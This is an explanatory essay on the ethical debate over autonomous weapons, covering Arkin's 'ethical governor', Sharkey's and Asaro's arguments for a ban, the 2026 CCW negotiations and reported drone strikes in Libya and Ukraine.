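# The ethical case for and against killer robots: Arkin, Sharkey, Asaro and human dignity

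## What do Arkin, Sharkey and Asaro disagree about?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. These weapons are popularly called "killer robots", although most look like missiles, drones or gun turrets. Roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued since the mid-2000s about whether armies should have them, and three academics have shaped much of the debate. Ronald Arkin thinks that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro campaign together for a ban, but their reasons differ.

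### Which weapons count

Military writers sort weapons by where a human stands in the "loop" of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person has picked the target and given the order. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, watches a video feed and releases each missile by hand. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles within seconds while an operator watches. Some weapons have a human neither in nor on the loop. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a small drone packed with explosive. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar of the right type.

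Harpy clearly fits the definition, and so does Phalanx in automatic mode, because the gun can fire without further action from its operator. Software that recommends a target to an officer, who then decides, falls outside it. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, makes this distinction for much of the AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East. The distinction is less firm than it sounds, because an officer who approves a long list of recommendations at a few seconds each is formally in the loop but may be deciding very little.

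Weapons that kill without a human decision on each target are also old. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, and naval air defences have fired automatically for decades. Critics worry about such weapons spreading from narrow settings, such as a missile closing on a ship in open sea, to towns and roads where the possible targets include people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, is mainly worried that whoever launches such a weapon probably cannot tell who or what it will strike, or when and where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

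Governments have recently come close to agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group of state delegates adopted a report covering weapons that can identify, select and attack targets, possibly with lethal effect, without an operator's intervention. The group excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Under that definition, a cruise missile that steers itself to a building its operators chose, at a time they chose, is not an autonomous weapon.

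### The two rules both sides argue from

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit how wars are fought. Two of its rules come up often in this debate.

Distinction is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. A soldier may shoot an enemy rifleman on a roof but not the shopkeeper hiding on the floor below. Clothing and weapons do not always show who may be attacked. The shopkeeper may own a gun, and the rifleman is also protected once he drops his weapon and raises his hands.

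Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It applies even when the target is lawful. A commander may bomb a large ammunition depot knowing that a civilian night watchman could die, but may not destroy a block of flats full of families to kill one sentry at its door. The law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time, which is why much of the dispute is about whether software could make that kind of judgement.

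### Three men and a committee

Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In research funded by the US Army in the late 2000s, he concluded that robots could eventually comply with the law of war more reliably than human soldiers, and so spare civilians. He designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. He prefers a moratorium to a ban while the research continues. He has never claimed that existing machines are good enough or that future ones would be perfect.

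Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, began warning about armed robots in the British press in 2007. He mainly argues that no machine can make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require, now or in the foreseeable future, and that states should therefore ban autonomous weapons before they spread.

Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, supports the same policy for a different reason. He holds that the decision to kill belongs to human beings, who have a duty not to hand it over to a machine, however well it performs.

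In September 2009 Sharkey and Asaro met in Sheffield with Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, and Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who had written about who could be held responsible for a robot's war crimes. The four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In their mission statement they called for urgent international discussion of an arms control regime for military robots. They proposed that states consider prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, on the principle that no machine should decide to kill a person. They also wanted limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled systems, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles and a ban on robot weapons in space. They feared that robots would make it easier for governments to start wars.

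The principle about the decision to kill applies however accurate the machine is, but Sharkey's best-known argument depends on the machine's accuracy. A single short document could include the principle and the argument because in 2009 both supported the same recommendation.

### Could a machine do it, and should it?

The debate combines an empirical question, whether a machine could make lethal decisions acceptably well, with a separate moral question, whether it should make them at all.

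A person can consistently answer yes to the empirical question and no to the moral one. Suppose a program predicted guilt more accurately than juries do. Someone could accept all the evidence of its accuracy and still refuse to let it convict anybody, because a society owes the accused a hearing before other people. On this view, the hearing is part of what makes a conviction just, rather than a means of reaching the right verdict. Asaro uses a similar comparison with the courts in his reasoning about war. The dignity argument has the same form, since it holds that being killed on a machine's decision wrongs the person killed, however accurate the machine is.

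It is just as coherent to see nothing wrong in principle with a machine choosing targets and still think that no machine does it well enough. Someone who holds only Sharkey's argument about judgement takes this view, and would have to drop the objection if the machines improved enough. That makes his argument easier to test than Asaro's, but also more vulnerable to progress in engineering. Sharkey has other arguments for a ban, so he would not stop supporting one after the first good field trial, though he would lose his main argument.

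Some people deny that the empirical and moral questions are separate. Strict consequentialists judge a weapon only by its results, here mainly the number of civilians killed, so for them the empirical answer decides the moral one. Arkin leans this way. He thinks that if robots would save civilian lives, there is a moral case for using them, and supporters of a ban would have to justify the civilian deaths that result from it.

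Arkin and Sharkey also judge "acceptably well" by different standards. Arkin compares the robot with soldiers as they actually behave, including those who commit crimes. Sharkey asks whether it has the abilities that the rules assume in whoever applies them, such as recognising a surrender or weighing a military gain against a family's lives. A robot might meet Arkin's standard by shooting fewer civilians than the average platoon, yet fail Sharkey's because it doesn't understand that a man waving a white shirt is surrendering. Part of their apparent disagreement about technology is therefore about which standard matters.

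### Where governments stand

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put autonomous weapons on their agenda, and in May 2014 Arkin and Sharkey debated each other before the delegates in Geneva. The CCW, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties, restricts weapons type by type through separate protocols. Campaigners often cite a 1995 protocol, which banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons. However, the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

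Most states want binding rules, though the number depends on the measure used. In October 2026 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Edwards reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen opposed. Fewer states supported negotiating from the expert group's draft, but their number rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

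In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate, and that states could adopt and revise non-binding rules faster than a treaty. It adds that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians. Arkin makes a similar claim, but he was careful to limit it to future weapons, while the United States applies it to weapons that states already have.

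On the other side, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses a worry like Sharkey's, that the machine will make mistakes. The ban on targeting people would also apply to accurate weapons, and the ICRC has defended it partly on ethical grounds. Many campaigners call for "meaningful human control", by which they mean that an informed human with time to deliberate should be responsible for each use of force. Japan stands between the camps. It told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones.

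These positions met at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. The delegates had several possible mandates for the expert group in front of them, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the one they adopted:

| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
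| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Negotiators then cut back the text over a night of closed talks, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which followed the drafts from Geneva. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning the wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected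 to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the same phrase in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the adopted final document contains no mandate to "negotiate" and leaves the expert group to recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, announced a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it a significant step forward. That claim has some merit, because the previous mandate, from 2023, required only a set of elements that an instrument might contain. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and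 immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The conference endorsed the elements the expert group had agreed on in September. These call for responsible human command and control, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and, where feasible, a way to switch the weapon off. Under them, responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complains that the group mostly restated general law and could not agree on what to prohibit.

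The expert group meets next in March 2027, but some supporters of a treaty have already given up on the group. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, urges frustrated states to take the matter to another forum. Rauf thinks they may do so if the next two years produce little, and points to the "Oslo Process", in which willing governments negotiated outside the deadlocked CCW and concluded a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

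## Would robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do?

Arkin thinks that robots eventually could, and his whole case for them depends on it. His argument has four steps:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war, and 150 years of treaties and training have not stopped them.
2. They do so largely out of fear, anger, revenge and the wish to stay alive, or because they see what they expect to see. A robot need have none of these failings.
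3. Robots could therefore commit fewer violations than soldiers in the same situation, and so kill fewer civilians.
4. If they can, there may be a moral imperative to use them.

Arkin himself uses the cautious "may" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He takes the idea of an imperative from Human Rights Watch, which said in 2003 that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided bombs. He thinks the organisation contradicted itself in 2012, when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons before anyone had found out whether they would spare civilians. The comparison with guided bombs is limited, however, because a person picks a guided bomb's target, and most of the doubt about autonomous weapons concerns how they pick their own.

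### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gave six reasons for his prediction in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). The most persuasive is that a robot does not need to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier has a few seconds to guess whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened civilian, and he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait because only hardware is at risk. It can also be built without the rage a soldier may feel when a friend is killed. It could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can before firing. A robot on patrol with soldiers could also record and report their crimes, and Arkin thinks its presence alone might make them behave better.

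His remaining reason is that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin calls this "scenario fulfilment", and his example is the USS Vincennes. In July 1988 this American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Crew members misread the ship's data, reporting that the aircraft was descending towards them when the data correctly showed it climbing. This fits Arkin's argument, but it doesn't prove that a machine would have held its fire. A climbing aircraft can still be a fighter, and the machine would have had to recognise this one as an airliner.

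The third step has a gap. Arkin writes that better compliance with the law "equates to a saving of noncombatant lives", but better compliance does not always mean fewer civilian deaths. The law permits some attacks that kill civilians, and an honest mistake may not be a crime. A robot without anger could commit fewer crimes than a platoon of soldiers and still kill more civilians by making more mistakes.

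### The survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army survey, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to a Pentagon release reproduced by beSpacific, behavioural health specialists travelled to Iraq in August and September 2006 and questioned soldiers and, for the first time, Marines. The team's stated mission was to assess the troops' mental health and the care they received, and the questions about ethics were new that year. The sample included 1,320 soldiers and a smaller number of Marines, and their answers were self-reported.

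About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was not necessary. Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. On other questions Arkin gives separate figures for the two services:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
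| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) includes a table of the 1,320 soldiers' answers. In it, 44% said they would report a comrade for such a killing, while Arkin's figure implies about 55%. The table also shows that 13% had damaged property needlessly and 6% had hit or kicked someone. According to the paper, the Army chose companies at random for the following year's survey, but within most of them the researchers could question whoever was convenient. If the 2006 team worked the same way, its figures describe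 only the troops it reached, not everyone in Iraq.

The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who replied that the troops were "not acting on those thoughts". That is a fair answer about their opinions on torture, but not about the tenth who admitted to mistreating people or their property.

The survey supports the first step of Arkin's argument, at least for American troops in Iraq in 2006. It also gives some support to the second, because angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians, and those who had lost a team member reported more violations too. However, none of the findings Arkin cites counts civilian deaths. They cover abuse, such as kicking a prisoner, and attitudes, such as contempt for Iraqis, which don't necessarily lead to killing. Troops may also have hidden what they did, even in an anonymous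 questionnaire. Other armies that might buy robots may also behave differently from the American troops surveyed.

Human misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to a study by Larry Lewis that Renic and Schwarz cite in a note in *Crimes of Dispassion*. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistaken shooting that happened when his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009, though he uses it to argue for human judgement. If errors of this kind cause so much of the harm, robots would have to be better than soldiers at recognising people, as well as calmer. Sharkey argues on technical grounds that recognising people is what robots do worst.

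### Arkin's moratorium

Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons, at least until governments agree on what they are regulating and research has shown whether the humanitarian gain is achievable. If it is not, he does not object to a ban. He doubts that this will happen, because he thinks researchers who gave up on the goal would in effect be giving up on artificial intelligence. He wants research to continue during the moratorium but does not say where research ends and development begins, and he sets no date or test for declaring the goal unachievable.

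Even after a moratorium, Arkin would restrict the robots to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them, in intense wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. These limits are sensible, but they weaken the link between his evidence and his conclusion, because the survey he cites describes soldiers in a counterinsurgency. Soldiers guarding a demilitarised zone may behave much better than soldiers who have spent a year on patrol in Baghdad, which would leave a robot less to improve on.

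Arkin has since worked with people who worry more about these weapons than he does. Georgia Tech's publication list, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes a 2019 proposal for regulating the weapons that he wrote with Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and four others. He does not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 that changes his position.

### Could the machine advise instead?

If Arkin is right that a machine can tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, an army could use the machine to advise the soldier and leave the decision to him, as Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. An army doesn't need autonomous weapons to remove a soldier's fear either, because a person who controls a weapon from a distance is already out of danger.

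The option of remote control seriously weakens Arkin's argument. He compares his robot with a frightened soldier on the spot, but an army that can build the robot can also give its sensors and software to a calm operator at a distant base. Most of his six reasons apply to that operator too. For example, a remotely controlled robot can take the same risk of waiting at a checkpoint as an autonomous one. To justify autonomy, Arkin has to show that involving the operator makes the results worse or is impossible.

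Arkin welcomes advisory systems for soldiers, but notes that the Vincennes crew had accurate data and misread it. He also points to documented abuses with Predator and Reaper drones, which had human operators, and he worries that killing from a distance numbs people. The philosopher Don Howard otherwise defends Arkin, but in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* he disagrees about the numbness. He says drone operators often watch a target for hours and get to know the family.

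The better reply is that no adviser can help an operator who has half a second to respond or whose radio link the enemy has cut. The need for speed is a good reason to automate defence against incoming missiles. Jamming is a weaker reason to automate attacks, since an army that loses contact with its drone can usually call the strike off. Asaro acknowledges that, under his alternative, a poorly trained person who presses a button to approve a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton. He therefore requires that whoever decides has training, information and time to deliberate, which armies may find expensive.

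### Could better training do the same work?

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, accepts that some soldiers behave badly but denies that robots would therefore behave better. He would instead spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training, closer monitoring and stricter accountability. Sharkey and Lucy Suchman, in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), add that armies should change the conditions in which that reasoning fails.

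Warner and colleagues tested part of this remedy in Iraq. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in an infantry brigade of about 3,500 taught their subordinates, who taught theirs, until everyone had taken part. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the soldiers in them should have done. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers anonymously before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

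That change is probably too large to credit to an hour or so of discussion alone. There was no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who have just heard the right answers may repeat them on a form. Violence was also falling in much of Iraq at the time, and Warner and colleagues found that heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. But misconduct rates were similar in the Army's 2006 and 2007 surveys, so the figures were not already improving before the training began.

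Arkin replies that training has limits. He thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the rules amid the horror of combat, however well an army prepares them. About two-fifths of the trained soldiers still would not commit to reporting a comrade. But an army can train its soldiers now and develop robots as well. Arkin therefore needs to show that robots would behave better than well-trained soldiers, which is harder than showing that they would behave better than the soldiers of 2006.

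### More strikes and more wars

The number of civilians killed depends on how many engagements there are, as well as the harm in each one. Asaro argues that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political opposition to going to war, so it may do so more readily.

Robots that kill fewer civilians per strike could still kill more in total if they lead to more strikes. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. It then buys autonomous drones that halve the average to 0.2. Because the drones are cheap and put no pilot at risk, commanders triple the number of strikes to 300. Each strike is safer for civilians, as Arkin predicted, but the yearly death toll rises to 60. When deaths per strike halve, the total falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

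The answer also depends on what the extra strikes replace. Suppose 100 of the 200 additional strikes replace artillery attacks that would have killed an average of 0.5 civilians each. The old total would then be 40 plus 50, or 90 deaths, so the new total of 60 would be an improvement. Judging whether the weapon would reduce civilian deaths therefore requires a forecast of how armies will use it, which tests of the weapon alone cannot provide.

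In his 2013 paper, Arkin lists among the objections that robots would lower the threshold for war, and says he has answered this elsewhere. One reply is that anything that protects soldiers has the same effect, including body armour and cruise missiles. This reply is especially strong against Asaro, because the remote control he recommends also takes soldiers out of danger. Howard adds that easier intervention might sometimes be good, for example to stop a genocide.

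Autonomy could still make the problem worse than remote control does. Remotely piloted drones need pilots, and a shortage of pilots limits the number of strikes. Asaro also fears that autonomous systems could start or escalate a fight that no political leader had chosen. He compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading drove the Dow Jones down by about 1,000 points. Some evidence suggests that commanders use a weapon more when it is easy to use, though this evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. Renic and Schwarz quote Barack Obama as saying that the machinery of the American drone programme "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

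### The robot on paper and the army that uses it

Renic and Schwarz, who work on the ethics of war, think defenders of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised robot that works as intended and a well-meaning army that uses it carefully. Real systems learn from data, need frequent updates and improve by making errors, and in war people die before those errors are fixed.

Renic and Schwarz's larger objection is that Arkin concentrates on preventing crimes of passion, such as a massacre by soldiers who have just lost friends, although some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described how moral restraint weakens when authorities approve the violence, when routine turns it into a series of small tasks, and when the killers stop seeing the victims as people. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead,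 which encouraged troops to count any dead villager as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all these tendencies, because the software reduces people to categories and its operators defer to results they cannot check. They say explicitly that they are not equating such weapons with genocide.

Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians partly supports his critics. It includes revenge and recklessness, but also punishing a population, gaining a strategic advantage and killing people who might fight later. Arkin says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But the last three are often policies, and a robot can carry out a commander's order without sharing the reasoning behind it. A robot without anger may also lack the reluctance that makes some soldiers refuse. Arkin would build in a power to refuse unlawful orders, though he concedes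 that armies may not want it. Howard similarly concedes that another military could design its robots to fire in cases of doubt.

However, history supports Renic and Schwarz less than they suggest. Human beings did the killing in Vietnam, and their capacity for mercy did not stop it. Renic and Schwarz admit that people are not a foolproof safeguard. They show how a machine could make cold violence easier, but they do not measure how often it would, or whether the effect would outweigh the crimes of passion that Arkin hopes to prevent.

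### What has happened in the field

Evidence from recent wars concerns both AI-assisted targeting and autonomous drones. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with ICRAC's co-founder Robert Sparrow, opens by warning that armies increasingly use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight. But no army or independent monitor appears to have published figures comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without AI-assisted targeting. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because deaths also depend on how much civilian harm commanders are willing to accept. The figures would also test something like a hurried version of Asaro's advisory system rather than Arkin's robot, because a person approves each target.

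A few attacks by autonomous drones have been reported. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces in Libya the year before. Two later cases come from Ukraine. In one, described by Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. He thinks they were probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area chosen for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Arkin, by contrast, has in mind a robot that holds its fire when in doubt. The Bakhmut attack also reveals little about whether such drones can spare civilians, because no civilians were reported to be there.

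On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent drones with AI guidance and no radio link to destroy fuel tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One failed to clear a building and exploded near people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians, although the three were not the target. He thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime in itself. If so, the order people gave before launch is partly to blame for the deaths, as is the drone's failure to clear the building.

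None of this compares machines with humans fairly. Nobody has published the number of autonomous attacks that harmed no one, so the three deaths can't be converted into a rate. Pilots steering drones by video have also killed civilians in the same war, but they were attacking different targets in different conditions. A fair test would compare both kinds of drone on the same kind of mission and count attacks as well as deaths. Better records may not become available, because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, when jamming cuts a drone off, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Arkin hoped that robots would report what they saw on the battlefield, but a drone can't do this if it flies without a link and blows itself up.

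## Can the laws of war be built into a machine?

Arkin tried to build the laws of war into a robot with his ethical governor, which checks each lethal action against coded rules before the robot takes it. He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. His group built a prototype and published the first results in 2009, all from simulations.

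The governor is one of four parts of the design in Arkin's 2009 book. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, describes the other three. One keeps the robot from choosing unlawful actions in the first place, one adjusts its rules after a mistake, and a "responsibility advisor" makes it possible to hold a human responsible for what the robot does.

### How the governor works

In the simulations, the robot's ordinary control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, which gave the governor something to stop. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the checks that each proposal must pass:

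1. The robot's perception system labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. The certainty must pass a threshold that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot may not fire, but it can try to get a better look.
2. Every prohibition must be clear. The prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when force may or must be used in a given mission.
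3. At least one obligation to fire must hold, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". It is not enough that the law permits the attack.
4. The software then searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with the least expected harm to civilians and their property. If every option would do more harm than the target's importance justifies, the robot may not fire.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the robot's planning software and its human operator. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly troops to take him prisoner.

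For the last check, the designers ranked targets by "military necessity" and set a limit for each rank:

| Military necessity of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 and 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The search starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable position for the first. It therefore finds the least harmful way to use a given weapon, but may never try a weaker weapon that would hurt nobody.

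The values in the table and the figures for each weapon were hypothetical. The simulations also assumed that the robot could recognise its targets accurately. Arkin and colleagues said that existing technology could not do this in most situations, though they expected machines to do it better than people eventually.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The first simulated case is loosely based on the American military's decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone finds enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. It identifies them with confidence and proposes to fire. But the governor blocks the attack because one of the prohibitions protects cultural property, and the designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

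Most people would probably approve of the result, but the rule that produced it does not protect mourners, so it would not have stopped an attack on the same funeral in an open field. The coded rule is also broader than the law it came from. The text stored with it forbids attacks on cultural property, while the logical formula forbids attacks on any target near such property. This translation is cautious, but the programmers had to rewrite the rule to make it computable, and a less cautious team could have made it narrower than the law.

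In the second case, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the rules of engagement require it. The search rejects positions from which the blast would reach the hospital, because the law forbids that, or damage the apartment building, because too many people would die. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allows the attack from there.

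The taxi's occupants may die because somebody rated the convoy's military necessity as 2. With a rating of 1, the table would have allowed no civilian harm and the governor would have blocked the attack. The software applied the rating consistently, but a person had to choose it and decide that the harm to a taxi's occupants counts as "low".

### Perception that others must supply

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from perception software that other people have yet to develop. By itself it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He goes too far when he adds that it has no inference engine, since the prototype did contain a simple logic interpreter. But the interpreter could only combine statements it received, such as "target is near a medical facility", and could not check whether they were true.

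Arkin can reply that he never claimed to have solved perception, and that a modular design can use better perception software when it arrives. The certainty threshold also makes the robot hold its fire when certainty is too low. However, this protects civilians only if the certainty figures are reliable. If the perception system mistakes a man's camera tripod for a rocket launcher with 95% certainty, the identification will pass a 90% threshold, and the later checks will treat him as a combatant.

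### Who counts as a civilian?

Sharkey's second objection would apply even to a robot with perfect sensors. He argues that a computer needs a precise procedure for identifying civilians, and that the law of war contains no definition a programmer could translate into one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

The best reply is that software no longer needs a definition to recognise something. Programs learn to recognise dogs from labelled photographs, although nobody has written a rule that separates every dog from every wolf. A program could learn to recognise uniforms and weapons in the same way.

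This works less well where the category depends on what people are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Asaro uses the ICRC's guidance to show how much interpretation this rule requires. To count as direct participation, an act must be likely to cause military harm, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. It must also cause that harm directly, in one step, and be designed to support one side of the conflict against the other.

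Suppose a farmer fires a rifle at soldiers approaching his house. If they have come to murder his family, he is defending himself and remains a protected civilian. If he is covering the retreat of a rebel unit, they may shoot him. A camera would record much the same scene in both cases. Asaro concludes that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, require whoever applies them to interpret the situation, and that the right interpretation can change within a day.

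Lawyers also disagree about what the rules mean. In a comment published with Park's summary, the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey points to a decade of heated debate about distinction and direct participation. She thinks Arkin is too optimistic about programming these concepts into robots. A programmer would have to choose one side of such a dispute, and every robot running the code would follow that choice.

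A soldier looking at the farmer may have no more information than a robot would, and a robot can take the risk of waiting. But a robot that held its fire in every doubtful case would be of little use in a war fought among civilians. Asaro's point is therefore strongest against using robots in counterinsurgencies, which Arkin also rules out. It is weaker against Arkin's proposal to use them for narrow missions in wars between states, where more of the targets are tanks or people in uniform.

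### Easy and hard proportionality

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm once someone has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example of an attack near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the deaths to fifty. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all when fifty children will die.

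Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) similarly argue in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* that precision is a measurable property of a weapon, while proportionality is a judgement about a particular context. They are writing about the decision to go to war, but the distinction applies equally to a single attack.

The governor does more than solve the easy problem, because it can block an attack if even the best available option would do more harm than the table allows. But the answer to the hard problem comes from people, who judged before the mission how many civilian deaths each kind of target could justify and put those limits in the table for the robot to look up.

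A commander could defend this arrangement because he can set the limits calmly and in advance, with a lawyer's advice, and the robot will not exceed them in anger. But a target's value can change after launch. A convoy that was worth some risk to civilians at noon may be worth none at two o'clock if its crews have abandoned it or the battle it was heading for is over. Sharkey also asks whether a strike might turn the local population against the attacker and so hurt the military aim it was meant to serve. A five-point scale does not account for that unless a person notices and changes the number.

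### A counter called "guilt"

Another part of Arkin's design, the "ethical adaptor", restricts the robot after it has done unexpected harm. It keeps a running total called guilt and applies this rule:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is the running total, Max_guilt is a preset limit, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot. When the total passes the limit, that set becomes empty (∅) and the robot can no longer fire. Lower limits disable the robot's most destructive weapons before that point. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

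Guilt rises when people criticise the robot or when the robot finds, after an attack, that it did more harm than it predicted. Each such attack adds a(β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of the harm, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more important missions.

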